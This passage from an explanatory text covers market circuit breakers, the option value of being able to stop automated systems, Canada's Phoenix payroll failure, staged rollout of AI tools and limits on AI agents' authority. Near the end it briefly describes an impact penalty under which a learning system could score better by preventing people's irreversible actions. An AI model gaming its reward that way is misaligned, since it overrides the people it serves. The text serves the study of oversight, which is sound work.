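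Regular drills reduce this risk. The European Commission requires firms to test their emergency arrangements every year, and to check that their systems and controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. A fallback has to do more than stop the system, since Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped.

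Simple checks require someone to define the unsafe state in advance. Height above the ground and money at risk are easy to measure, but a wrongful refusal of credit is not. Open-ended work has the same problem. A permission limit can stop an AI agent from deleting a database, and automated tests can catch some faults in its code, but no short list of checks can establish that a large new program does everything its users need.

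## Trading halts and market circuit breakers

Because a firm's checks cover only its own orders, exchanges add circuit breakers that stop trading for everyone. These rules are much cruder than the programs they stop. A firm's software may use thousands of signals, while the American market-wide breaker uses one number, the fall in the S&P 500 index since the previous day's close.

A crude rule can work whatever the cause of the fall, and traders can know in advance exactly what it will do. It also makes all firms pause together, which better trading programs would not do. A firm that stops selling in a falling market loses money if its rivals carry on, so no firm wants to stop first, even if all would gain from a few minutes' pause. Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that the system's founders expected a time-out to keep a panic from pushing prices too low, not to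 change their direction. A halt also gives the clearing house, which guarantees trades, time to collect money from traders with losses.

American exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. A presidential commission had found that the disorder that day had itself interrupted trading. The commission preferred halts designed in advance to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", as quoted in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and FINRA.

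### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report.

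At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using both manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time.

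The algorithm sold faster when trading was busier, but busier trading did not mean more buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts it sold and then tried to resell them. When they could not find enough other buyers, they sold to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. At 9% of trading volume, that activity alone would have led the algorithm to sell about 2,400 more.

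By then, the outstanding orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The fund company was selling an average of about $205 million a minute, enough to use up those orders in 17 seconds.

At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause (CME Group, 2010), so orders to buy could build up. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

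The fund company's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. This suggests that the crash came from a temporary shortage of buyers, which a short pause can relieve. It does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, since low prices would have attracted some buyers anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a regulatory advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

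In the share market, automatic pauses made matters worse. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had set their systems to stop after a large price move, so that staff could check the data and assess the risk. This was prudent for each firm, but the exchanges stayed open and other people kept selling. Some of their orders could be matched only with placeholder quotes, which market makers had set far from any realistic price because they were required to keep quoting. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges and FINRA later cancelled these trades.

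CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while sellers kept trading. An automatic stop that protects one institution can therefore harm a system in which many institutions use similar stops.

The market-wide breaker did not trigger that day because it required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell only about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, since the rules did not allow that halt after 2:30 p.m.

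### Current American rules

Regulators responded by lowering the thresholds, shortening the halts and allowing them later in the day. They also replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 as the reference index. The table shows how the current rules apply if the index closed at 6,000 the previous day.

| Level | Fall from previous close | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
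| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A computer checks the index every second from 9:30 a.m. If it reached 5,580 at 11:00, trading in all shares and share options would stop until 11:15. Levels 1 and 2 can each stop the market only once a day, so trading would continue if the index recovered and then fell to 5,500. The next halt would come at 5,220.

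Regulators have found these thresholds by trial and error.

| Rules adopted | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow (12%) | 400 points (19%) | None |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | None |
| 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% |

The first two sets of rules defined thresholds as fixed numbers of points, which become smaller percentages as the index rises. On 27 October 1997, the 350-point threshold stopped trading after a fall of only 4.54%. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the Dow had fallen another 200 points and the market had closed for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low, because the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised the thresholds in 1998 and lowered them again after the flash crash.

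### Price bands for single stocks

A separate rule limits the price of each stock. Under the exchanges' joint *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, a computer averages the stock's trade prices over the past five minutes and sets a band around that average. The band usually extends 5% or 10% to each side, according to *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020).

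If the average is $100 and the width is 5%, nobody can trade the stock below $95 or above $105. Suppose the lowest asking price falls to $95. Trading can continue if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at that price or sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading and later reopens it.

The bands move with the average, so sudden changes trigger a pause but gradual ones don't. A stock that falls steadily by $1 a minute is only about $2.50 below its five-minute average at any moment, so it could go from $100 to $80 in 20 minutes without a pause. The market-wide rule compares the index with the previous day's close, so a gradual fall in the whole index would trigger it if the fall were large enough.

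The main change in 2025 and 2026 concerns overnight trading. In April 2026, the SEC allowed Nasdaq to extend its trading day from 16 hours to 23, five days a week (Arnold & Porter, *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours*, 2026). The market-wide circuit breaker does not monitor the index until 9:30 a.m., so it offers no protection overnight. In August, the SEC approved overnight price bands for individual stocks (SEC, 2026).

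These temporary bands apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The exchanges copied them from the private trading venues that already operate at night, and will use data from the first phase to propose new ones, according to their "limit up, limit down" (LULD) Plan submission. The exchanges expected preparations for the longer hours to begin on 6 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026).

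The exchanges did not change the daytime bands, and their *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust them. The exchange operator Cboe (2026) describes work with other exchanges on common procedures for stopping and restarting trading.

### A thousand pauses in one morning

On 24 August 2015, single-stock pauses were so frequent that they may have added to the disorder. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, counted more than 1,300 pauses that day, some within a minute of a security opening or reopening. More than 1,000 of them affected 327 exchange-traded products, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares represent a basket of investments.

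An ETF normally trades close to the value of the stocks it holds because firms buy whichever is cheaper, the fund or the stocks, and sell the other. They cannot do this safely if the fund or many of its stocks may stop trading at any moment. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that morning, as the SEC's chair said in remarks quoted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

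The initial fall followed losses in Asian markets and was not caused by the pauses. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the ETF pauses to a surge in trading at a time when firms willing to trade were withdrawing. Funds that followed the S&P 500 more closely were more likely to pause. The SEC also blamed orders to sell at any price. The episode shows a weakness of giving each part of a connected system its own breaker, since stopping one part can make the others harder to price.

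### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large stocks would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the index reached both thresholds. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in a draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, report that it reached the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. The index reached both again on 7 January, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

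The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly, before another small fall stopped trading until the next day. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to calm the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news and made price swings larger.

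### Four halts in March 2020

Trading had never halted under the current American thresholds before the COVID-19 pandemic. It then halted four times in ten days, each time after a 7% fall.

| Date in 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | 12.0% |
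| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Price swings within the day eased after trading resumed, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, with advice from large trading firms, and swings might have eased without a halt. The index also fell further after every halt.

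*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which measures how trading changed around the halts and subtracts the change in a comparison group. It finds that the halts increased price swings immediately after reopening and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. They also increased trading and encouraged people to buy the stocks that had fallen most. It concludes that, on balance, the halts helped to stabilise the market. The comparison is difficult because the halts stopped trading in every American stock at once, leaving no unaffected stocks from the same moments.

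The halts exposed practical problems too. CME learned of each halt on a conference call and then had to stop its futures by hand, which took about a minute. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began. On 16 March, the market stopped one second after opening, before most S&P 500 stocks had held their opening auctions. Over 28% of stocks listed on the two main exchanges had at least one single-stock pause that month, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

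### A halt caused by a cooling fault

On 28 November 2025, trading in CME futures and options stopped for hours because a cooling system failed at a Chicago data centre (ThinkAdvisor, *CME Restarts Most Operations After Hours-Long Outage*, 2025). No rule had triggered the halt, and traders did not know when it would end.

Oklahoma Farm Report's *What Happened When the CME Went Down* (2025) reports that in the first hour after trading resumed, the price of corn futures moved about five times as much as in the first hour of the previous ten trading days, and volume was almost nine times as high. The outage came the day after Thanksgiving, so some orders might have built up anyway. Still, the comparison suggests that restarting a system can be as difficult as stopping it.

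### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker may make the event it guards against more likely. As prices approach the threshold, traders who fear a halt may hurry to sell before it begins. Their sales push prices closer to the threshold, which gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how it could happen even when every trader is calm and well informed. In a simple version of the model from the 2017 draft, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. Optimists borrow money from pessimists to buy more shares. Without a breaker, the share price is the average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by each group's wealth.

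Now suppose the market closes when the price reaches a threshold. Optimists who still owe money could not sell if bad news arrived during the closure, and might default. They must therefore sell shares to the pessimists to repay their loans before the market closes. The price has to fall to what the pessimists will pay, no matter how little of the total wealth they own. Optimists who expect this start to sell earlier, so the price falls and becomes more volatile even before the halt.

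In an invented example, optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $90.

| Share of wealth held by pessimists | Price without a breaker | Price when the market closes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $95 | $90 | $5 |
| 10% | $99 | $90 | $9 |

The threat of a trading halt has a larger effect when there are fewer pessimists, because a small group of pessimists normally has little influence on the price. A market in which nearly everyone is optimistic and heavily in debt could therefore react badly to an approaching halt.

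In the model, a tighter threshold reduces the chance of the very largest gaps between a day's highest and lowest prices, but it increases price swings within the day and makes moderately large gaps more common. Because of the effect, regulators who choose a threshold using data from before a breaker existed would also underestimate how often prices will reach it, and could set it too tight.

In the published version of the model, circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off. They do harm by preventing people from trading to share risk and good by preventing irrational speculation, so the overall effect depends on which kind of trading is more important.

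Chen and colleagues tested the theory on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how they measured the market's distance from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, trading increased, sharp falls became more likely and volatility rose at an accelerating rate.

The model predicts this pattern, but bad news could produce much the same one. A market close to the 7% threshold has already fallen sharply, and more bad news may be arriving. The simple model also keeps the stock market closed until the end of the day, whereas the first two American halts last only 15 minutes, which gives traders less reason to rush to sell beforehand.

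The exchanges' working group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell 6.1% on 11 March 2020 without going on to 7%, and 12.2% on 16 March without reaching 13%. These cases show that prices can come close to a threshold without reaching it, but they are weak evidence on whether a threshold makes prices fall faster. Kodres looked at the same month and thought that prices did accelerate towards the threshold. Researchers at WFE, the exchanges' industry federation, found instead that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. There were only four halts that month, too few to settle whether the effect exists.

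### Why the studies disagree

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 volatility interruptions on two large European exchanges. These halts briefly stop trading in one security when the next trade would fall outside a preset price range. As prices approached the limit, trading slowed, price swings became smaller and traders placed less aggressive orders. Falling prices even began to recover before the halt.

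Some of these limits were public and others were secret. Clapham found no magnet effect with either kind. If traders had been rushing to trade before a halt, the effect should have been stronger with the public limits, because traders knew where those limits were.

This result and the model of Chen and colleagues can both be right, because the halts differ.

| | American market-wide halts | China's halts, January 2016 | European volatility interruptions |
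|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | All shares and share options | The whole stock market | One security |
| How long | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day after a 20% fall | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day after a 7% fall | A short time |
| Magnet effect | Disputed | Found by Wang and colleagues | Not found by Clapham |

In Chen and colleagues' model, traders sell early because they fear being unable to change their holdings for a long time. A trader who owns one paused European stock can still reduce the risk by selling similar stocks or index futures, and can usually wait for trading to resume. On 4 January 2016, a Chinese investor could not sell any shares during the first halt, and a second halt could prevent selling until the next day. The model would predict a strong magnet effect in China and a weak one in Europe.

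Sifat and Mohamad reviewed the research and found mixed results, partly because exchanges have such different rules. Method also matters, since many early studies used daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the last few minutes before a halt. The difference-in-differences study does not contradict the magnet effect, because its main findings concern what happened after trading resumed.

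A breaker could use a better trigger than price. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (2019), Lera, Sornette and Ulmann also predict a magnet effect from a model, but find that it is weaker when the breaker responds to volatility instead of price. Hui Chen recommends looking for direct evidence that the market has stopped working properly. Such evidence was easy to find in May 2010, because more than 99% of the morning's E-mini buy orders had disappeared. In March 2020, Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market neared the threshold, and thought the market would probably have managed without the halts.

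However, a more sophisticated trigger based on several measures of market health would be harder for traders to predict than a 7% fall, which they can calculate themselves. Regulators would also have more settings to get wrong. A wider threshold is a simpler way to avoid unnecessary halts, particularly in markets where large price changes are normal.

### Stopping other automated systems

An institution outside finance can use a circuit breaker if it can quickly measure a sign of trouble. In Robodebt, an obvious sign was the number of new debts, which rose about fiftyfold with automation. A rule that stopped the system at ten times the old rate would have worked even if nobody had noticed the fault in income averaging. But the government wanted to find more debts, so officials might have raised the limit. The rule also would not have caught a system that made false claims at the old rate.

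Stopping has to leave the system in a safe state. The Australian government could have paused debt collection with little harm, but pausing benefit payments for a month would have left people unable to buy food. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database to a new server may leave neither copy working. The designer can reduce this risk by dividing the job into steps that the agent either completes or reverses, and letting it stop only between steps.

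Restarting needs a plan as well. After a market-wide halt, exchanges first collect orders and then reopen each stock with an auction. Since October 2020, CME has reopened its main share-index futures five minutes before the stock market, so that investors have a recent price to guide them. Other automated systems can also build up a backlog during a halt. A lender that pauses its software for a day may return to twice the usual number of applications. If it processes them all at once and has not fully fixed the fault, it makes mistakes twice as fast. It could instead release a small batch, have staff check the results, and then increase the pace.

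Exchanges also rehearse market-wide trading halts. While preparing a test in 2019, they discovered that they had different plans for opening the day after a 20% market fall, and they agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. Some members of the New York Stock Exchange group still have to take part in at least one industry-wide test a year, according to NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026).

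Buyers withdrew from the market in 2010, and something similar could happen in other industries. If every lender stops its model when defaults rise by the same amount, borrowers could lose access to credit all at once in a recession. A regulator could ask lenders for their thresholds and check how many would stop their models at the same time.

Many services cannot pause without causing harm. An ambulance service cannot stop sending crews for 15 minutes while engineers check its software. It needs a simpler way to assign crews, such as sending the nearest free one, and staff who have practised using it.

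## Reversible decisions and the value of being able to stop

An ambulance service that trains staff to assign crews by hand pays for a backup it hopes never to need. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts the cost of the training but can miss the value of being able to stop using the automated system. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified the general problem: when a choice can't be undone and people will know more later, such analysis leaves out the value of being able to change course. The economist Claude Henry published the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

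### What ordinary sums leave out

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. An owner can develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, so developing in the first period also determines the land's use in the second. The owner will not learn which use is worth more in the second period until that period begins.

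A conventional analyst replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages and compares the totals. Fisher admits to having done this too. The method assumes that the owner must decide now for both periods, although an owner who preserves the land can still choose later. The difference is the option value:

option value = average of max(*D*, *P*) − max(average of *D*, average of *P*)

*D* and *P* are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving. The owner chooses after learning the truth in the first term and before learning it in the second. Option value is never negative, because the owner can always ignore new information. It does not depend on risk aversion, so an owner who cares only about average outcomes should still count it.

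### A system that may be flawed

The same reasoning applies to an automated system. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being sound, in which case it gains 10 per period, and a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case it loses 60 per period. The overseer learns which it is after one period. The average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 per period, so committing irreversibly for two periods is worth 6.

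A version that can be stopped is worth 1 less in each period, perhaps because the old process must be kept available. Its expected value is 2 in the first period. The overseer keeps it for the second period only if it is sound, so its expected value in that period is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit for both periods | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Use the stoppable version | 2 | 8.1 | 10.1 |
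| Use the stoppable version, but learn nothing | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the sacrifice is *c* per period, the stoppable version is worth 12 − 1.9*c*. This is better than committing as long as *c* is below about 3.2, almost a third of what a sound system gains. Before subtracting the sacrifice, the option to stop is worth 6, because it gives a 10% chance of avoiding a second loss of 60.

If the overseer learns nothing after delegating, it gives up some value for a switch it never has reason to use, and would do better to commit. Fisher makes the same point about land. The right to postpone a decision is valuable only if the owner expects to learn something and can still act on it. In the example, an overseer with a 50% chance of noticing the flaw after one period gets 7.05 from the stoppable version. Committing is better if that chance is below about a third.

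In the one case in ten where the system is unsound, the switch reduces a loss of 120 to 61. In the other nine, the overseer ends up with 18 instead of 20, so including the switch will usually look like a mistake afterwards.

The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When an overseer can choose how much to invest, the prospect of learning more may sometimes justify a larger first step. For example, a firm that buys machinery now and hires workers once it knows the price of its product may want more machinery so that it can produce more if the price is high. Earlier researchers took such cases to mean that the irreversibility effect often fails. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds much more widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

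### Undoing, switching off and going back

People use "reversible" for three different things.

| What the overseer wants to do | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Undo one decision | Cancel a mistaken loan approval | A record of the decision and a remedy that still works |
| Switch the system off | Stop it from deciding new applications | Someone with the authority and means to stop it |
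| Return to the old way of working | Have staff assess applications again | Enough trained staff, with working tools and up-to-date records |

An institution may be able to stop an automated system, undo its effects or return to the old way of working without being able to do the other two. A trading halt stops new trades but leaves the completed ones in place. Australia stopped using Robodebt's income averaging in 2019, but the courts were still approving compensation in 2026. The ability to return to the old way of working is the easiest to lose without noticing, because nobody tests it while the new system is running.

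Canada's Phoenix federal payroll system, which was conventional automation rather than AI, is a documented case. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. It expected to save about C$70 million a year, largely by cutting about 1,200 pay advisor posts in separate departments. It replaced them with 550 posts at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, 460 of them for advisors.

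The government moved the work to Miramichi before the new software, Phoenix, was ready, and many experienced advisors did not go. By July 2015 each advisor there could handle only about 150 employees' files, compared with 184 before the move, and the plan required 400 once Phoenix was running. The executives in charge had just cancelled a trial in one department because the software had major defects and rescheduling the trial would have delayed the launch.

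In February 2016, the consultancy Gartner recommended that the Canadian government start using its new pay system, Phoenix, in a few departments with simple pay rules, and run the old system alongside it. The executives in charge launched Phoenix later that month without considering the advice. In all but one of the scenarios in their contingency plan, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problems.

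Returning to the old system would have been hard. The centre handled pay for 184,000 employees, and at 150 files per advisor, it would have needed about 1,230 advisors to do so on the old system. It had 460. The audit did not examine events after the launch, so it does not establish that a return was impossible, but turning the old software back on would not have brought back the people who knew how to use it. An official told the Senate of Canada that the government went into "full crisis mode" and hired more staff.

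Errors in employees' pay totalled more than C$520 million by June 2017. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* reports a backlog of over 233,000 pay transactions in September 2025. Fixing the problems has cost more than C$5 billion, according to an official quoted in CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025). Missing functions and poor testing caused much of this, so the staff cuts were not the only cause. Still, the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* lists "reduced capacity too early" among the project's main failings.

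A slow return to the old process also reduces option value. In the worked example, if rebuilding that process takes half of the second period and the flawed system has to keep running meanwhile, the stoppable version is worth 7.05 instead of 10.1. If rebuilding takes more than about two thirds of the period, the overseer would have done better to commit.

### Whether staff lose the skill

Staff who keep their jobs may still get worse at doing the work unaided. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. Some doctors use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

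*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, when working without AI help. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the AI came into routine use. The study compared the periods before and after, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a warning sign that needs further testing.

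*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

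| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly, but some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes detection rates as low as about 23%, so the trial cannot rule out a loss almost as large as the one in the other study. The two studies suggest that skill loss is possible but not inevitable, and neither shows what happens after many years of use.

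An institution can measure how well its staff work without the system by having them handle a share of cases on their own. This also helps them keep their skills. If the system is better than the staff, though, the people whose cases go to staff get worse results.

### Staged authority

An overseer can also avoid depending on a system too early by giving it authority in stages:

1. **Trial beside the old process.** The system produces an answer for every real case, but staff decide without seeing it. The overseer compares the two.
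2. **A small share of cases.** The system decides perhaps 5% of cases, chosen at random, and staff decide the rest.
3. **Expansion on stated evidence.** Before the trial, the overseer writes down which results would justify a larger share and which would reduce it.

A trial that runs the system alongside the old process, with staff still making the decisions, puts nobody at risk from the system. But it cannot show what would have happened if staff had decided differently, such as whether applicants they refused would have repaid. Finding that out requires letting the system decide some real cases, and choosing those cases at random makes the comparison with staff fair.

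Starting small reduces both early gains and early losses, so it is most useful when the early losses could be large. In the worked example, using the stoppable version on only 5% of cases in the first period reduces its total value from 10.1 to 8.2, because the overseer gives up most of that period's expected gain. But if a flawed system would lose 120 a period instead of 60, starting with 5% of cases raises the total value from 4.1 to 7.9.

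These figures depend on a small trial revealing the flaw. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a trial of 500 cases has a 39% chance of including at least one example. A trial of 3,000 cases has a 95% chance, but someone still has to recognise the fault.

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez also reviews, shows how evidence can build up in stages. Researchers randomly assigned women to have their scans read with AI support or by two people, the standard method. An early safety check on 80,033 women found no decline in cancer detection. Across all 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The researchers had to wait longer to count cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which could include some the AI had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and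 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Each stage has to last long enough for problems to appear. Phoenix was also rolled out in stages, to 34 departments in February 2016 and the other 67 in April. The original plan left seven months between the stages, but executives shortened the gap to two months to save money or time. According to the Senate testimony, officials at first thought the pay errors were isolated and recognised major problems only in June. With the original gap, they would have known about the problems before the second group joined.

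*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that wants a firm to expand a risky technology in stages. It distinguishes learning by doing, which requires using the technology more widely, from learning by waiting, which requires only time. In the model, expansion is irreversible and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm is also more eager to expand, because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

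They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm may expand at each date and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose on its own information, so it doesn't need to know what the firm knows. If a firm that is keener to expand than the regulator stays below the cap, it has probably learned something discouraging or expects to, and its caution helps everyone else too. The paper leaves open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

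### When refusing is also irreversible

A hospital that refuses to use a good diagnostic system can do permanent harm, because a patient cannot get back the months lost to a late diagnosis. If about half the women in the Swedish trial had the standard reading, that reading found roughly 75 fewer cancers among them than AI support would have. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers found with AI support would never have caused harm, so the harm to these women is unknown.

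The objection is a good reason not to treat inaction as the safe default, but it applies to waiting, not to keeping the ability to stop. The table repeats the worked example with a larger gain from a sound system, as might happen if the system prevented many late diagnoses. It assumes that an overseer who waits one period still learns whether the system is sound.

| Gain per period if sound | Commit now | Wait one period | Start now with the stoppable version |
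|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 30 | 42 | 27 | 46.1 |

With the larger gain, waiting is much worse than committing blindly. The stoppable version is still 4.1 better than committing blindly, because its advantage depends on the loss it avoids, not on how good the sound system is. If the flaw shows up only in use, waiting is even worse, because the overseer learns nothing about the flaw by waiting.

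Some decisions do harm that cannot be undone by reversing them. A court can cancel a detention order, but it cannot return the time already spent in jail. Early review can limit that time. If a judge reconsiders every automated recommendation to detain after two days, a defendant held by mistake spends two days in jail instead of weeks or months, provided the judge catches the mistake. Release can also lead to permanent harm if the defendant seriously injures someone, so the court has to compare the permanent harms on both sides.

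### Small steps that add up

A series of reversible steps can end in a commitment that nobody chose. Suppose that each month a lender transfers another 5% of its applications to an automated system and lays off one of its original 20 loan officers. It could undo any single step by hiring one person. After 20 months, it has no loan officers left and nobody to train new ones.

Reviewing each step separately will not catch this, so the overseer also needs a limit on the combined effect of the steps, such as the longest acceptable time for staff to take all the work back. Before each expansion, the overseer can estimate how long that would take afterward and refuse any step that would exceed the limit. An occasional day of working without the system would test the estimate.

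Keeping the old process is expensive, and the pressure to drop it grows as the new system takes over. Canada planned to run its Phoenix payroll system alongside the replacement, Dayforce, for several years. In January 2026 it shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two systems. The change may be sensible, since Phoenix is a poor fallback, but it leaves less time to find faults in Dayforce.

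### Caution without an end

Precaution can also block better systems indefinitely, because there is always more to learn. In 2023, many public figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and arguing that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident the effects would be positive. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge the letter premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up. A good outcome is only weak evidence that caution was a mistake, though, because an overseer who gives something up for the ability to stop a system usually turns out not to need it. Their stronger point is that some of the knowledge came from building the systems.

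Rapid progress gives firms another reason to wait. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), an investor, models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Faster expected progress can make deploying now less attractive than waiting if the installed system would capture little of the later improvement. The model has only two dates, so the firm cannot wait indefinitely, but a real firm could find the same reason to wait every year. Tewari points out that a system with replaceable parts reduces this problem because the firm can benefit from later improvements without starting again.

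An overseer can prevent endless delay by stating what they expect to learn and by when, and what they will do if the evidence does not arrive. Once nobody expects to learn more, waiting has no option value. In the worked example, an overseer who has stopped learning and still refuses the system gives up an expected gain of 3 every period.

### Teaching systems to avoid irreversible steps

Some researchers have tried to make learning systems prefer reversible actions. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues trained simulated robots with two controllers, one to do the task and one to return the robot to its starting state. If the second controller estimated that it could not return the robot after the next step, it took over before the robot took that step.

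In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed reducing a system's reward when its actions ruled out situations that would otherwise have remained possible. A system would lose reward for breaking a vase, for example, because nobody could restore it. If the penalty instead covered every departure from the starting state, a system could score better by preventing other people's irreversible actions, such as eating a meal.

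Later researchers tested related penalties in larger simulated worlds. These penalties are much harder to apply to office work, where the designer would have to specify which of countless possible changes matter. Designers of AI agents can instead make actions reversible from outside the model, with backups, version histories and a delay before changes take effect.

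## Giving AI agents less authority than they could use

Like most limits on AI agents, backups and delays work from outside the agent's model, so nobody has to understand it. The model is far too large for anyone to read the way they could read a scorecard, so an institution that wants to know the worst an agent could do has to control what the agent can reach, spend and change.

Take an online shop that receives 2,000 refund requests a day and wants software to handle them. The shop and its figures are invented.

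### Whether the job needs an agent

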